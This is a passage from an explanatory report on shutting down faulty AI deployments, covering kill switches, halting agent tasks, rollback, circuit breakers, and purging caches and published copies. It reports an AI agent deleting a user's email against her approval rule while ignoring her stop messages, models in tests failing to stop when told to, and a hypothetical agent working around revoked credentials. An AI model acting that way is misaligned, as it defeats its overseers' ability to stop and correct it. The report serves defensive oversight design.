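3. **Wait, then count.** Once the ten minutes for finishing accepted requests have passed, any remaining calls come from code that ignores the flag or from features that are meant to keep running. If every call carries the name of the feature that made it, the team can tell them apart, and any unnamed call needs investigating.

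Suppose the shop finds that 3% of its 100,000 daily answers bypass the flag:

| Source | Answers a day | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool | 1,200 | 2.4 |
| Version 4 of the phone app | 900 | 1.8 |
| Nightly messages about late parcels | 600 | 1.2 |
| Partner shops | 300 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3,000 | 6 |

Six harmful answers a day is far fewer than 200, but they continue until someone closes the gap. The 56-minute shutdown described earlier produced about eight harmful answers, and a 3% gap produces that many in 32 hours. If customers report only 1 harmful answer in 20, the first complaint will take more than three days to arrive, on average. Staff who believe the assistant is off may then assume the customer is mistaken, or blame a stored answer. Stored answers can keep appearing, but this count excludes them because they involve no model call.

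A short test can underestimate the gap. In ten minutes the assistant normally writes about 694 answers. If the shop runs the test in the afternoon, the nightly job is idle and the other three sources make about 17 calls, for a measured gap of 2.4%. A monthly job would be even easier to miss. The team should start scheduled jobs by hand during the test, or check at least a month of logs for callers that were inactive during it.

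A count of zero does not prove that the switch reaches everything. If 694 calls would be normal and none appear, the same arithmetic as for rare harmful answers rules out, with 95% confidence, only gaps larger than about 3/694, or 0.43%. A gap just below that would still let through about 430 answers a day, about one of them harmful. Some gaps open only in unusual conditions. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could still access pornography behind X's age checks, but only under specific conditions. X corrected this after Ofcom raised it.

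Between live tests, the shop can have its code record the flag's value with every model call. The share of calls without a recorded value is a daily estimate of the share that the switch doesn't reach, and measuring it doesn't interrupt the service. The estimate misses code that reads the flag, records "off" and calls the model anyway, so it can't replace the live test.

Giving each product its own credential makes the count easier and provides a cruder way to close a gap. If the email tool ignores the flag, the shop can cancel that tool's credential and leave its other products running. With an alert for any credential or machine that calls a model for the first time, the team would also learn about a new route before the next incident.

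## Stopping work in progress and correcting its effects

Even a switch that covers every route stops only work that has not yet begun. When the shop's engineer turns the assistant off, some answers are partly displayed on customers' screens, jobs are waiting in queues, and an agent may be partway through a long task. Other work has finished and has already affected bank accounts, inboxes and customer records.

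### Answers, queues and open conversations

Most chat products display an answer word by word as the model produces it. If the app just cuts the answer off, a customer may see only "You can return the heater within 60 days unless". The app should replace this fragment with the fixed reply, though some customers will already have read the fragment.

The second flag check, just before the model call, stops queued jobs from running, but the shop still has to decide what to do with them. The nightly program writes 600 messages about late parcels, so if the shop holds the jobs and turns the assistant on again after two days, 1,200 messages will go out at once, many about parcels that have since arrived. The shop can prevent this by giving each job an expiry time.

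Returning to the earlier model may not correct conversations that are already open, because each prompt includes the conversation so far, including the faulty model's answers. The earlier model may then repeat an invented 60-day returns period, since it appears in the transcript as something the shop has already promised. The shop could delete the faulty model's answers from open conversations or restart those conversations. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the shop has to correct those too.

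### Agents in the middle of a task

Suppose the shop asks an agent to refund the delivery charge on 600 late parcels, and it pays one refund every ten seconds. The program reads the flag once, at the start:

```
if read_flag("assistant-mode") is not "live":    # runs once
    stop
for parcel in late_parcels:                      # runs for 100 minutes
    agent checks the order and calls the refund tool
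```

After 20 minutes and 120 refunds, an engineer sets the flag to "off". The new value may reach the program's memory in 200 milliseconds, but the program never checks the flag again. The agent pays the remaining 480 refunds over the next 80 minutes.

Programmers often read a flag only once per task because changing the prompt or model partway through can give inconsistent results. The shop can keep both fixed during a task and still read the emergency setting before every tool call. It can also revoke the agent's credentials or end its process.

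| Method | Refunds after the shutoff | Half-finished state |
|---|---|---|
| Flag read only at the start | 480 | None, because the task runs to the end |
| Flag read before every tool call | At most 1 | A customer may have a refund but no email about it |
| Credentials revoked | 0 to 90 | The same, and the agent may react to the errors it gets |
| Process ended | At most 1 | The shop may not know whether the last refund went through |

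Reading the flag before every tool call takes almost no time, since the rules are already in memory. The check belongs in the program that runs the tools. But if the agent passes all 600 parcels to one bulk-refund tool, that program checks the flag only once, before the batch starts, so the tool also needs to check the flag as it works through the batch.

Revoking credentials works even if the agent's code never reads the flag. The next refund fails if the refund service checks each credential against a central list, but if the service accepts signed tokens until they expire, the agent can continue until then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes a sample record in which an agent's token lasts 900 seconds, long enough for the refund agent here to issue 90 more refunds. The agent may also try to work around the error, for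 instance by offering discount codes instead.

Ending the process is the bluntest way to stop work in progress. If it happens during a payment, the shop can't tell from its own records whether the money moved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes an "idempotency token" among the things a program should save just before an action takes effect. For a payment, the token is a unique number attached to the request. If the payment company supports these tokens, it can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice, so the shop can safely resend the request to find out what happened.

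Tallam also describes two milder interruptions. A pause suspends the agent and saves its state so it can continue later. Narrowing removes some of the agent's permissions while it works. An agent that loses access to the refund tool mid-task can still tell the customer that a person will handle the refund, which leaves fewer customers with half-finished transactions.

### The OpenClaw case of February 2026

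On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that she could not stop an AI agent from deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program she ran on a Mac mini at home and controlled by chat from her phone.

Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for the conversation and compressed the older parts, a process called compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails while she messaged it to stop. She stopped it only by running to the Mac mini and killing the processes there.

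The messages failed because of their wording. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reports that a reply on X pointed out that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Yue's screenshots show "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but never the word by itself.

Most of the evidence comes from Yue. Krebs on Security (2026) relied on her posts, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the case as something she reported, and PC Gamer acknowledges that it might not be real. Willison (2026) describes her screenshots, in which the agent runs commands to move mail to the trash, including one for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. The best independent support is in the release notes for *openclaw 2026.2.24*, which list "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact words "do not do that" as new phrases that end a task. These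 phrases evidently had not worked before, so the account of why she couldn't stop the agent from her phone is credible. It is less clear how much mail she lost permanently, since people can usually recover mail from the trash for a while.

A longer list of stop phrases only partly fixes the problem, because a frightened user will use phrases that aren't on it. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a stop phrase must be the whole message. By default, any other message sent during a task goes to the model as guidance for its next step. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, which is a weakness when the agent itself is malfunctioning. A restart may not end the task either, because version 2026.9.2 resumes eligible interrupted tasks afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*.

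In tests, some models have also failed to stop when instructed, so a stop control should act directly on the program that runs the model. In the shop, that means a button outside the chat that makes the server stop the program. A rule such as "ask before deleting" belongs in the code of the delete tool, where compaction cannot remove it.

### Compensating actions

Stopping an agent leaves its finished actions in place. To offset them, Tallam proposes a rollback step, which requires the runtime (the program that runs the agent) to do three things:

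1. It saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, before the agent acts.
2. It keeps a list of every action since the checkpoint that changed something outside the agent, with a compensating action for each where one exists.
3. When somebody orders a rollback, it runs the compensating actions and restores the saved state.

The idea comes from the saga pattern, an older method for long business transactions that pairs each step with another that offsets it. The list must contain enough detail for the runtime to act on. For an updated record, that means the old value, the new value and the record's identifier, not just "Record updated". For a refund, it means the amount and the payment company's reference.

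Tallam sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires an agent to get explicit permission before taking a non-compensable one. Sending an email is the standard example of an action with no inverse. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and judge reversibility by what happened in the world, not by the state of the database, since a customer has still received a refund even if the shop later reverses it. By that standard, few of the effects in this table are fully reversible.

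| Effect | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | Ask for the money back, or write it off | The customer has spent it |
| False message | Send a correction | The customer acted on the first message or misses the second |
| Faulty code merged into a program | Revert the change | Data that the code altered while it ran |
| False entry in a customer's record | Restore the old value | Copies in other systems, and decisions based on the entry |
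| Return wrongly refused | Reverse the decision and pay | The customer has thrown the product away |

Restoring an old value can itself do damage. Suppose the agent enters a wrong address and the customer corrects it the next day. A rollback that restores last week's address erases the correction. The program should therefore compare the record with what the agent wrote before it changes anything:

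```
for action in actions_since(checkpoint), newest first:
    if action has no compensating action:
        send it to staff
    else if the record no longer matches what the agent wrote:
        send it to staff
    else:
        run the compensating action and log the result
restore the agent's saved state
```

This gets harder when several agents change the same records at once. Tallam adopts a standard method for detecting conflicting changes but does not work out the details. The prototype tests only the part of the system that decides whether to allow an action. Tallam acknowledges that existing software falls furthest short of the design on rollback.

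The shutdown can also block the corrections. If the shop turns off the refund tool and then discovers that the assistant wrongly refused 50 customers, a correction program that uses the same tool can't refund them. Corrections need their own flag and credentials, and an ordinary program should carry them out rather than the model that made the mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues want a compensating action specified in advance for every tool with a reversible effect, so that an automatic control can run it without waiting for a person to handle a ticket.

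Delaying an action often costs less than correcting its effects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that others have time to respond. If the shop held every refund for an hour, it could cancel all the refunds from a 56-minute fault before any money moved. Customers would barely notice, because a card refund normally takes days to arrive. The stop control would also have to block the waiting payments, or they would go out on schedule.

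### Stopping a whole fleet

A circuit breaker is an automatic control that halts activity when some measurement crosses a limit. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, one could trip when an agent exhausts its budget, makes a burst of attempts to exceed its authority, gets too many errors from its tools or behaves unusually. The same fault can affect all of a company's agents at once, so a fleet-level breaker suspends a whole class of them, such as every agent that can pay refunds.

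In this design, someone is accountable for each halt. A governing body sets the limit, not an individual programmer, and particular people hold the formal right to trip the fleet-level breaker. The log records when and why the halt happened. The halt also preserves each agent's state, which gives investigators something to examine and makes half-finished tasks easier to sort out than they would be after a plain shutdown of every process.

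*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers with several levels. The mildest level slows particular agents by limiting their requests or raising the cost of their transactions, and the most severe pauses all non-essential agents. Activity resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Any breaker is limited because it reacts to harm that has already happened. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order was within its agent's own limit, yet the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its total limit. A breaker with instant information held exposure to 1.03 times that limit. With a lag of 50 time steps, as long as the burst of buying,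 exposure ended at 2.2 times the limit, so the breaker achieved very little.

Mohammadi's alternative is a shared budget that the agents draw on before they act. The system estimates how much the company could lose on each order after any recovery, and refuses the order if adding that amount to the total already reserved would exceed the company's limit. Otherwise, it reserves the amount. None of the 300 simulated runs exceeded the limit. But a budget equal to the limit admitted only 14% of the purchases in the burst, and some of those refused may have been sensible. The estimates must also be right, and losses can still exceed the limit if many orders go bad for the same reason. The simulation used invented agents and assumed probabilities, though the advantage of checking before payment doesn't depend on the exact figures.

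In the earlier attack on the shop, a script obtained 200 refunds a minute, while customers normally receive about 208 an hour. Suppose the shop sets a limit of 300 an hour. A breaker that counts payments five minutes late allows about 1,000 more refunds after the attackers reach the limit, while a budget that the program checks before each payment allows no more. Once the budget runs out, real customers have to wait for staff until the hour ends, and the shop would need a higher limit for its busiest hours.

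### Finding the affected refunds

The shop pays about 3.5 refunds a minute, so the 56-minute fault affects about 194 of them. If each refund's log entry includes the model version and the flag's value, staff can search for those 194 and review them in about six and a half hours, at two minutes each. Otherwise, they have to review all 5,000 of the day's refunds, which takes 167 hours.

A search that stops at the moment of the shutoff will miss some of the refunds. The engineer changed the flag 45 minutes into the fault, and the assistant paid about 38 of the 194 refunds after that, while the change was spreading and accepted requests were finishing. The log should therefore record the flag value that the task read, not the value in the flag service when the refund went out.

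The model version is even more useful after a staged rollout. A faulty model that ran for 30 days on 1% of customers would have issued about 1,500 of the shop's 150,000 refunds. Reviewing those takes 50 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 150,000. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the version doesn't help, and the shop has to search by time, starting from the last test the model passed.

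Whether the review is worth doing depends on the fault. If 1 conversation in 500 goes wrong and refund conversations go wrong at the same rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 194 refunds is wrong, so staff could reasonably check the largest refunds and a sample of the others. If the fault affected how the assistant calculated refunds, most of the 194 could be wrong, so staff should read them all.

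The assistant wrote about 3,900 summaries during the fault, perhaps eight of them harmful, and reading them all would take 130 hours. A program can instead label them all as unreliable within minutes, so that employees who open a record see the warning. The earlier model can then write new summaries from the original conversations, and staff can start by reviewing cases where the old and new summaries disagree.

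### Michigan's automatic fraud decisions

A fault that lasts two years leaves much more to correct. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set penalties. The system's history is unusually well documented, though it was not a language model.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That stopped new automatic accusations, but the state kept collecting money on the old ones because the decisions had already reached a downstream system that nobody had turned off. In January 2017, 17 months later, a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection until staff had reviewed each case,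 the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The number of cases under review also grew. By December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 and overturned 93%, and it was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to FOX 17 (2016). The final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

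| How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. In others, the system had relied on an employer's wage figures for a whole quarter, although the person had not earned the money during the weeks of the claim. The 44% reversal rate is a poor result for human involvement, although investigators may have received the harder cases.

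By August 2017, two years after the automatic decisions ended, the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for hardship was not approved until about eight and a half years after the shutoff. People sued in 2015, and the state announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A court approved it in January 2024, with payments due that quarter, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Lawyers had to set up a website to find eligible people. It drew 9,989 submissions, and just over 3,000 people were to receive money, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

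An operator that stops making faulty decisions should also stop enforcing past ones until it has checked them. Michigan could have done this in 2015 without knowing which accusations were false. The shop could likewise suspend any account restrictions it imposed because of the assistant's summaries.

### False entries in medical records

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong in National Health Service (NHS) records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 of these tools are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device.

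Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that a patient agreed to AI transcription and later found a medical letter stating that she had used psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. A clinic can turn off its scribe in a minute, but the letter stays in the record, and the next doctor may copy the claim into a referral or change a prescription because of it.

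The patient found this error by reading the letter. A doctor checking old notes might not have noticed it, since the sentence looks correct to anyone who doesn't remember the conversation. If a scribe turns out to be faulty, the clinic should therefore send the affected notes to the patients rather than rely on staff alone to review them. Some patients won't reply, and some won't recognise a wrong dose, so staff still have to check the entries that could cause the most harm.

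### Who finds and tells the people affected

Suppose the shop sends its summaries to a separate company that decides which customers may return goods without a receipt. The faulty assistant falsely records that several customers admitted damaging their purchases, and the returns company refuses their returns. Only the shop can tell which summaries came from the faulty model, and only the returns company knows whose returns were refused, so neither can identify the affected customers alone. Information was similarly divided when Cloudflare's faulty bot scores led its customers' own rules to block real visitors.

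*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that when agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can control the whole system. Each must still control its own agents, but oversight and the tracing of responsibility must extend across all the organisations. The two companies can find the affected customers only by combining their records, so every summary needs an identifier that both companies keep.

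Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A shop covered by the regulation must therefore tell the returns company about a corrected summary, but the article does not settle who should reopen the refusals. Liability for the harm is even less settled. Darapaneni and colleagues find that no legal system yet divides it among the model's provider, the deployer and the others in a chain, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. They expect courts to treat an agent as its deployer's instrument, which would usually make the shop the first party to be held liable.

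The companies' contract should set out each company's duties. The shop, which learns of the fault first, should send the returns company the identifiers of the suspect summaries within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. The returns company should suspend decisions based on those summaries, reopen the refusals and write to the customers, because it knows what it decided and can reverse it. The shop should pay for this work, or the returns company will have a reason to look less carefully. If the returns company doesn't act by the deadline, the shop should contact every customer whose summary is suspect, even though most will have suffered no harm.

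Both companies also have to keep their logs long enough. In 2017, Michigan's reviewers were still examining decisions from 2013. If the shop deletes its model versions after 30 days and a false summary first causes a refusal after two months, neither company can identify the other customers.

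## Removing cached and published outputs

A flag check placed just before the model call does not stop the 30,000 stored answers that the shop serves each day. Other copies are in places the shop does not control, such as search engines and web archives.

### Where the copies are

An exact-match cache stores an answer under a key, usually a hash of the whole request, and returns it when an identical request arrives. A semantic cache also reuses stored answers for similar questions. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares the list with those of earlier questions, and reuses an answer if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of web pages on servers near readers. If the shop publishes AI-written answers on its help pages, many readers will get them from the CDN without contacting the shop's own servers.

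| Place | Usual lifetime | Who can delete the copy | How to confirm deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match cache | Minutes to a day | The shop | Repeat the question and check that the cache reports a miss |
| Semantic cache | Hours to a day | The shop | Ask the question in several wordings |
| CDN | Minutes to weeks, depending on the shop's settings | The shop, with the CDN's purge tool | Load the page from several countries |
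| Browser or phone app | Until the page reloads or the app clears its history | The customer, or the shop if the app accepts a delete command | No full check, because offline phones can't report back |
| Search index | Until the search engine revisits the page | The search company, often at the site owner's request | Check the request's status and search for an exact sentence |
| Web archive | Indefinite | The archive, on request | Open the archived address |
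| Retrieval store | Until somebody removes the document | Whoever runs the store | Search for the sentence and rewordings of it |
| Training data | Indefinite | The publisher can withdraw a dataset but not recall downloads | None that finds every copy |

Cache lifetimes vary widely between products. Cloudflare's AI gateway keeps an answer for five minutes if the app supplies its own cache key and nobody has set a lifetime. *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries*, from the gateway company API7, gives defaults of one hour for exact matches and 24 hours for similar questions. Helicone, which sells monitoring and caching for AI apps, allows lifetimes of up to 365 days, so bad answers stored during a one-hour fault could keep reaching customers for a year.

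Lifetimes also add up when one cache feeds another. If a CDN fetches a page containing an answer that is already 23 hours old and keeps the page for 24 hours, readers can see the answer for 47 hours. The shop should therefore delete the answer from its own cache before purging the CDN. Otherwise, the CDN may fetch the harmful answer again a second later.

An answer can return through a retrieval store even after every cache is empty. Suppose an employee pastes the assistant's invented 60-day returns period into a help document. Retrieval then adds the claim to the prompt, and even the earlier model repeats it as shop policy. If the shop also trains a later model on past conversations, that model may learn the claim too. If the shop labels AI-written text with the model version, it can find and exclude that text before it is retrieved or used for training.

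Providers' prompt caches are a different thing and need no purge. They store a processed form of the input, such as the standing instructions at the start of every prompt, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The model still writes a new answer each time. (The caching bug in Claude Code likewise affected the model's earlier reasoning, not stored answers.)

### When the app checks the cache before the flag

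Programmers like to check a cache first because a hit saves all the later work. In the invented shop, the code might look like this:

```
# faulty order
answer = cache.get(question)
if answer exists:
    return answer
if read_flag("assistant-mode") is "off":
    return fallback(question)
answer = run_assistant(question)
cache.save(question, answer, lifetime = 24 hours)
return answer
```

The fault then unfolds as follows:

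1. At 9:10 a customer asks whether a recalled heater is safe. The faulty model says yes, and the app stores the answer.
2. At 9:45 an engineer sets the assistant to "off".
3. At 10:30 another customer asks the same question. The app finds the stored answer and returns it, so it never reaches the line that reads the flag.
4. The app keeps giving this answer until 9:10 the next morning, while the flag says "off" and the count of model calls is zero.

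The 56-minute fault produced about eight harmful answers. If the app stores all eight and serves each one 20 times in the 24 hours after the feature is switched off, customers receive 8 × 20 = 160 more harmful answers. If 1 customer in 20 reports them, the shop gets about eight complaints.

The example assumes that all eight answers were to popular questions. Eight typical answers would do much less damage, because the shop reuses each stored answer only 0.3 times on average (30,000 reuses for 100,000 new answers). Reuse is very uneven, since hundreds of people may ask about a recall on the day the news breaks, while hardly anyone repeats a question about one customer's odd-sized lampshade.

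Checking the flag before the cache lookup fixes the app's own code, but a gateway can reintroduce the problem. According to its documentation, the gateway Hadrian looks in its cache for an exact match, then for a similar question, and forwards the request to the model only if it finds neither. If the shop puts its emergency check at the forwarding step, cached answers will bypass it, so the check has to come before the gateway's first lookup. No order of checks in the shop's code can stop a CDN or a phone from showing a copy it already holds.

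### A key that retires old answers

Turning the assistant off is only one possible response. If the shop returns to the earlier model and leaves the assistant running, the app still reads the cache, and the faulty model's answers are still in it. A key that includes the versions of everything that shaped the answer prevents this:

```
# corrected order
mode = read_flag("assistant-mode")
if mode is "off" or "fixed reply":
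    return fallback(question)           # never save this reply

version = (model_version(mode), prompt_version,
           documents_version, cache_generation)
key = hash(version, customer_group, question)

answer = cache.get(key)
if answer does not exist:
    answer = run_assistant(question, version)
    cache.save(key, answer, lifetime = 24 hours)
return answer
```

When an engineer switches to the earlier model, the model version in the cache key changes, so the app no longer retrieves the faulty answers, though they remain in storage until they expire. If the faulty model is still writing an answer at the moment of the switch, the app saves it under the faulty model's version, and new requests don't retrieve it. With an unversioned key, that answer could enter the cache a few minutes after a purge and stay there for 24 hours.

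Some products build most of the cache key automatically. Helicone creates a new entry whenever any parameter of the request changes, unless the customer tells it to ignore that parameter. Cloudflare lets customers set custom keys, and requests with the same key share an answer, so an app that builds its key from the question alone will keep serving the old model's answers after the model changes.

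Neither approach helps if the provider changes the model without changing its name. In that case, an engineer can raise `cache_generation`, an ordinary numeric flag, from 7 to 8, and every stored answer goes out of use at once.

The cache key should include the customer group because two people can ask the same question and need different answers. The shop might give loyalty members 60 days to return a product and everyone else 30. API7's post makes the same point about customers in different regions or with different access rights, who can send identical prompts. An answer that mentions a particular person's order should not enter a shared cache at all.

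A semantic cache must filter entries by prompt version. If the app instead adds "prompt version 12" to the question before comparing meanings, the same question with "prompt version 11" will still look almost identical.

### Waiting, deleting everything or changing the version

Suppose the shop has returned to the earlier model and kept the assistant on. It has three main ways to deal with the eight harmful answers:

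| Method | Further harmful answers | Extra model calls in the next day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | 160 | None | The harm continues for up to 24 hours |
| Delete everything | None from this cache | Up to 30,000 | Sudden load on the model |
| Change the version | None from this cache | About 1,200 | Works only if the key already contains the version |

Waiting for a cached answer to expire is reasonable when the error is a wrong opening time, but hard to defend when the answer gives advice about a dangerous heater. Waiting also may not work, because some caches restart an answer's lifetime each time they serve it, so a popular answer never expires.

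If each new answer costs one cent, deleting the whole cache costs the shop at most $300. The load is a bigger concern, because just after the deletion all 90 or so requests a minute go to the model, instead of the usual 69. That 30% increase is manageable, but a site that normally answers 73% of requests from its cache would send nearly four times as many as usual to the model, and could exceed its provider's limits. Google Cloud had a similar problem when its restarting servers overloaded their database. The shop can limit the jump in load by deleting the cache while the assistant is off, then bringing the assistant back for a growing share of customers.

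Changing the version requires few extra calls here because the earlier model's stored answers are still available, except for the 4% or so that expired during the 56 minutes. However, each new model or prompt starts with an empty cache, so every release requires up to 30,000 extra calls, and a team that edits its prompt every day will benefit much less from caching. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an assistant that can give safety advice. If the faulty version has been live for more than 24 hours, it wrote everything in the cache, and going back to the earlier model means refilling the cache from empty, as after a full deletion.

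To delete only the eight answers, the shop would have to know which eight they are. In a semantic cache, it would also have to find the answers stored for similar questions, because the faulty model may have answered several wordings of the heater question. Once the shop deletes the best match, the cache can return the next best.

### Wrong matches in semantic caches

A semantic cache can also cause harm when every answer in it is correct, because it can return the answer to a different question. "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" look similar but need different answers. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measures how often such mismatches happen.

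The test used two public sets of questions: 60,000 from a site where people compare chatbots and 150,000 from search logs. The cache started empty and received the questions one at a time, in their original order. For each one, the program found the most similar earlier question and checked whether the similarity was above the threshold. It counted a reused answer as correct if the dataset's labels put both questions in the same group. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

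| Questions | Similarity threshold | Requests answered from the cache | Requests given a wrong answer | Reused answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7% |
| Chatbot | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7% |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.66% | 17% |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.37% | 13% |

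A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong answers. For chatbot questions, however, raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 did this only because the cache reused fewer answers, and the ones it reused were wrong about as often as before. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found many labelling errors among the most similar pairs, and Xin and Abouelseoud say that their absolute error rates are overstated.

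They also tried adding a small model that checks whether a stored answer fits the new question before the customer sees it. An off-the-shelf checker helped a little with the chatbot questions but made results worse on the search questions. After training on examples from each dataset, the checker beat a plain threshold at all 18 settings tested across these two datasets and a third. At the same error rate, the best gains in reuse ranged from 0.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The check takes about 33 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a shop to use. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the mix of questions changed and the training became harmful, which is discouraging for a shop whose products and policies change every season.

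The datasets contained only single questions. A cache that compares only the latest message would do worse in a conversation, where the meaning of a question like "Can I still return it?" depends on earlier messages.

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a more extreme result. In a test on 10,000 synthetic shopping requests that were alike in form but differed in details such as the item and price, every answer that GPTCache, a widely known semantic cache, reused was wrong. The test suited the researchers' own method, which stores a small program for filling in the details. Real customers' questions vary more, though shops do get many that differ only in the product name.

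Better tuning can recover only part of the loss. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026), which tested 19 models on 74,265 queries, attributes the rest to how many questions in the data truly match.

If 7% of the shop's 30,000 reused answers were mismatched, that would be 2,100 a day, ten times the number of harmful answers from the faulty model. Most would be irrelevant, and the customer would ask again. Some could be harmful, such as an answer about a safe heater given to the owner of a recalled one. Returning to an earlier model would not fix this. The cache needs its own flag so that an engineer can turn off reuse for similar questions and leave the assistant running.

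### Shared ChatGPT conversations, 2025

Once an answer is on a public web page, other organisations copy it too. ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and, by ticking a further box, let search engines list it. In July 2025 Fast Company found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. They didn't directly identify the users, but several contained details that could help someone work out who wrote them, according to Fortune (2025).

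On 31 July OpenAI removed the box. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the option "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" and that the company was working to remove the listed conversations from search engines, according to GRC Report's *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Privacy Concerns*. Ordinary shared links remained. Search Engine Journal warned that, at the time, deleting a conversation from one's ChatGPT history did not delete its public link. Deleting the conversation now deletes the link too, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, but users still can't set a link to expire, and a recipient who has continued the conversation keeps a separate copy.

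Kravcenko (2025), who writes about search engines, says Google's results cleared in less than 24 hours, with Bing and some non-English versions taking longer. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google, but that 110,000 were still in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told the site that OpenAI had not asked the archive to exclude them and that the archive would probably have agreed. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) described these as accessible through internet searches, which is a little misleading because Google no longer showed them, though anyone who knew where to look in the archive could read them in full.

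Other people had made copies as well. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that one researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations that Google had listed. A post on julian-b.xyz from 2025, titled *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, describes using the archive's list of addresses to gather 143,142 shared links from six chatbots, some of which contained passwords for other services.

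Academic researchers used the archive in the same way. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, published a dataset of 142,808 shared conversations, of which 102,740 came from ChatGPT. They removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details, had ethics approval, and restricted the data to non-commercial research. They also suggest using it to train models. A year after OpenAI's clean-up, on 1 August 2026, the researchers behind *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) downloaded a version that still had 94,086 ChatGPT conversations. (The smaller number reflects a language filter and is not evidence of deletions.)

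OpenAI dealt well with the copies that were easiest to find. A request to the archive in the first week would have taken almost no effort and removed the largest known public collection, though not the copies that people had already downloaded. A site can also block the archive's crawler in advance, and Fortune (2026) reports that 241 sites had done so by April 2026.

To remove a page from search results, a site can add a "noindex" instruction to the page, which asks search engines not to list it. This can fail if the site also uses a robots.txt file to tell their crawlers not to open the page, because the crawlers then never read the instruction. The search engine may still list the page's address if another site links to it.

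That conflict was present when shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results in July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) found a noindex instruction on the shared pages and a robots.txt rule that kept Google from reading it. The reporter could not determine whether the instruction was there before the conversations appeared, so the conflict may not have caused the indexing.

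For a faulty help page, the shop can follow the steps in Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*:

1. **Hide the page.** The site's owner requests a temporary block, which usually takes up to a day. The request must cover every address that leads to the page.
2. **Remove the content.** The shop deletes the page so that its server returns a "not found" or "gone" code, puts it behind a password, or adds noindex. It should not use robots.txt for this.
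3. **Check the result.** The tool shows whether Google has accepted the request. The block lasts only about six months, so a shop that forgets the second step may see the page return.

This affects only Google, so the shop has to repeat the work for other search engines. It also has to ask each archive and site that has copied the text to remove it. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* tells users the same about conversations they have made public.

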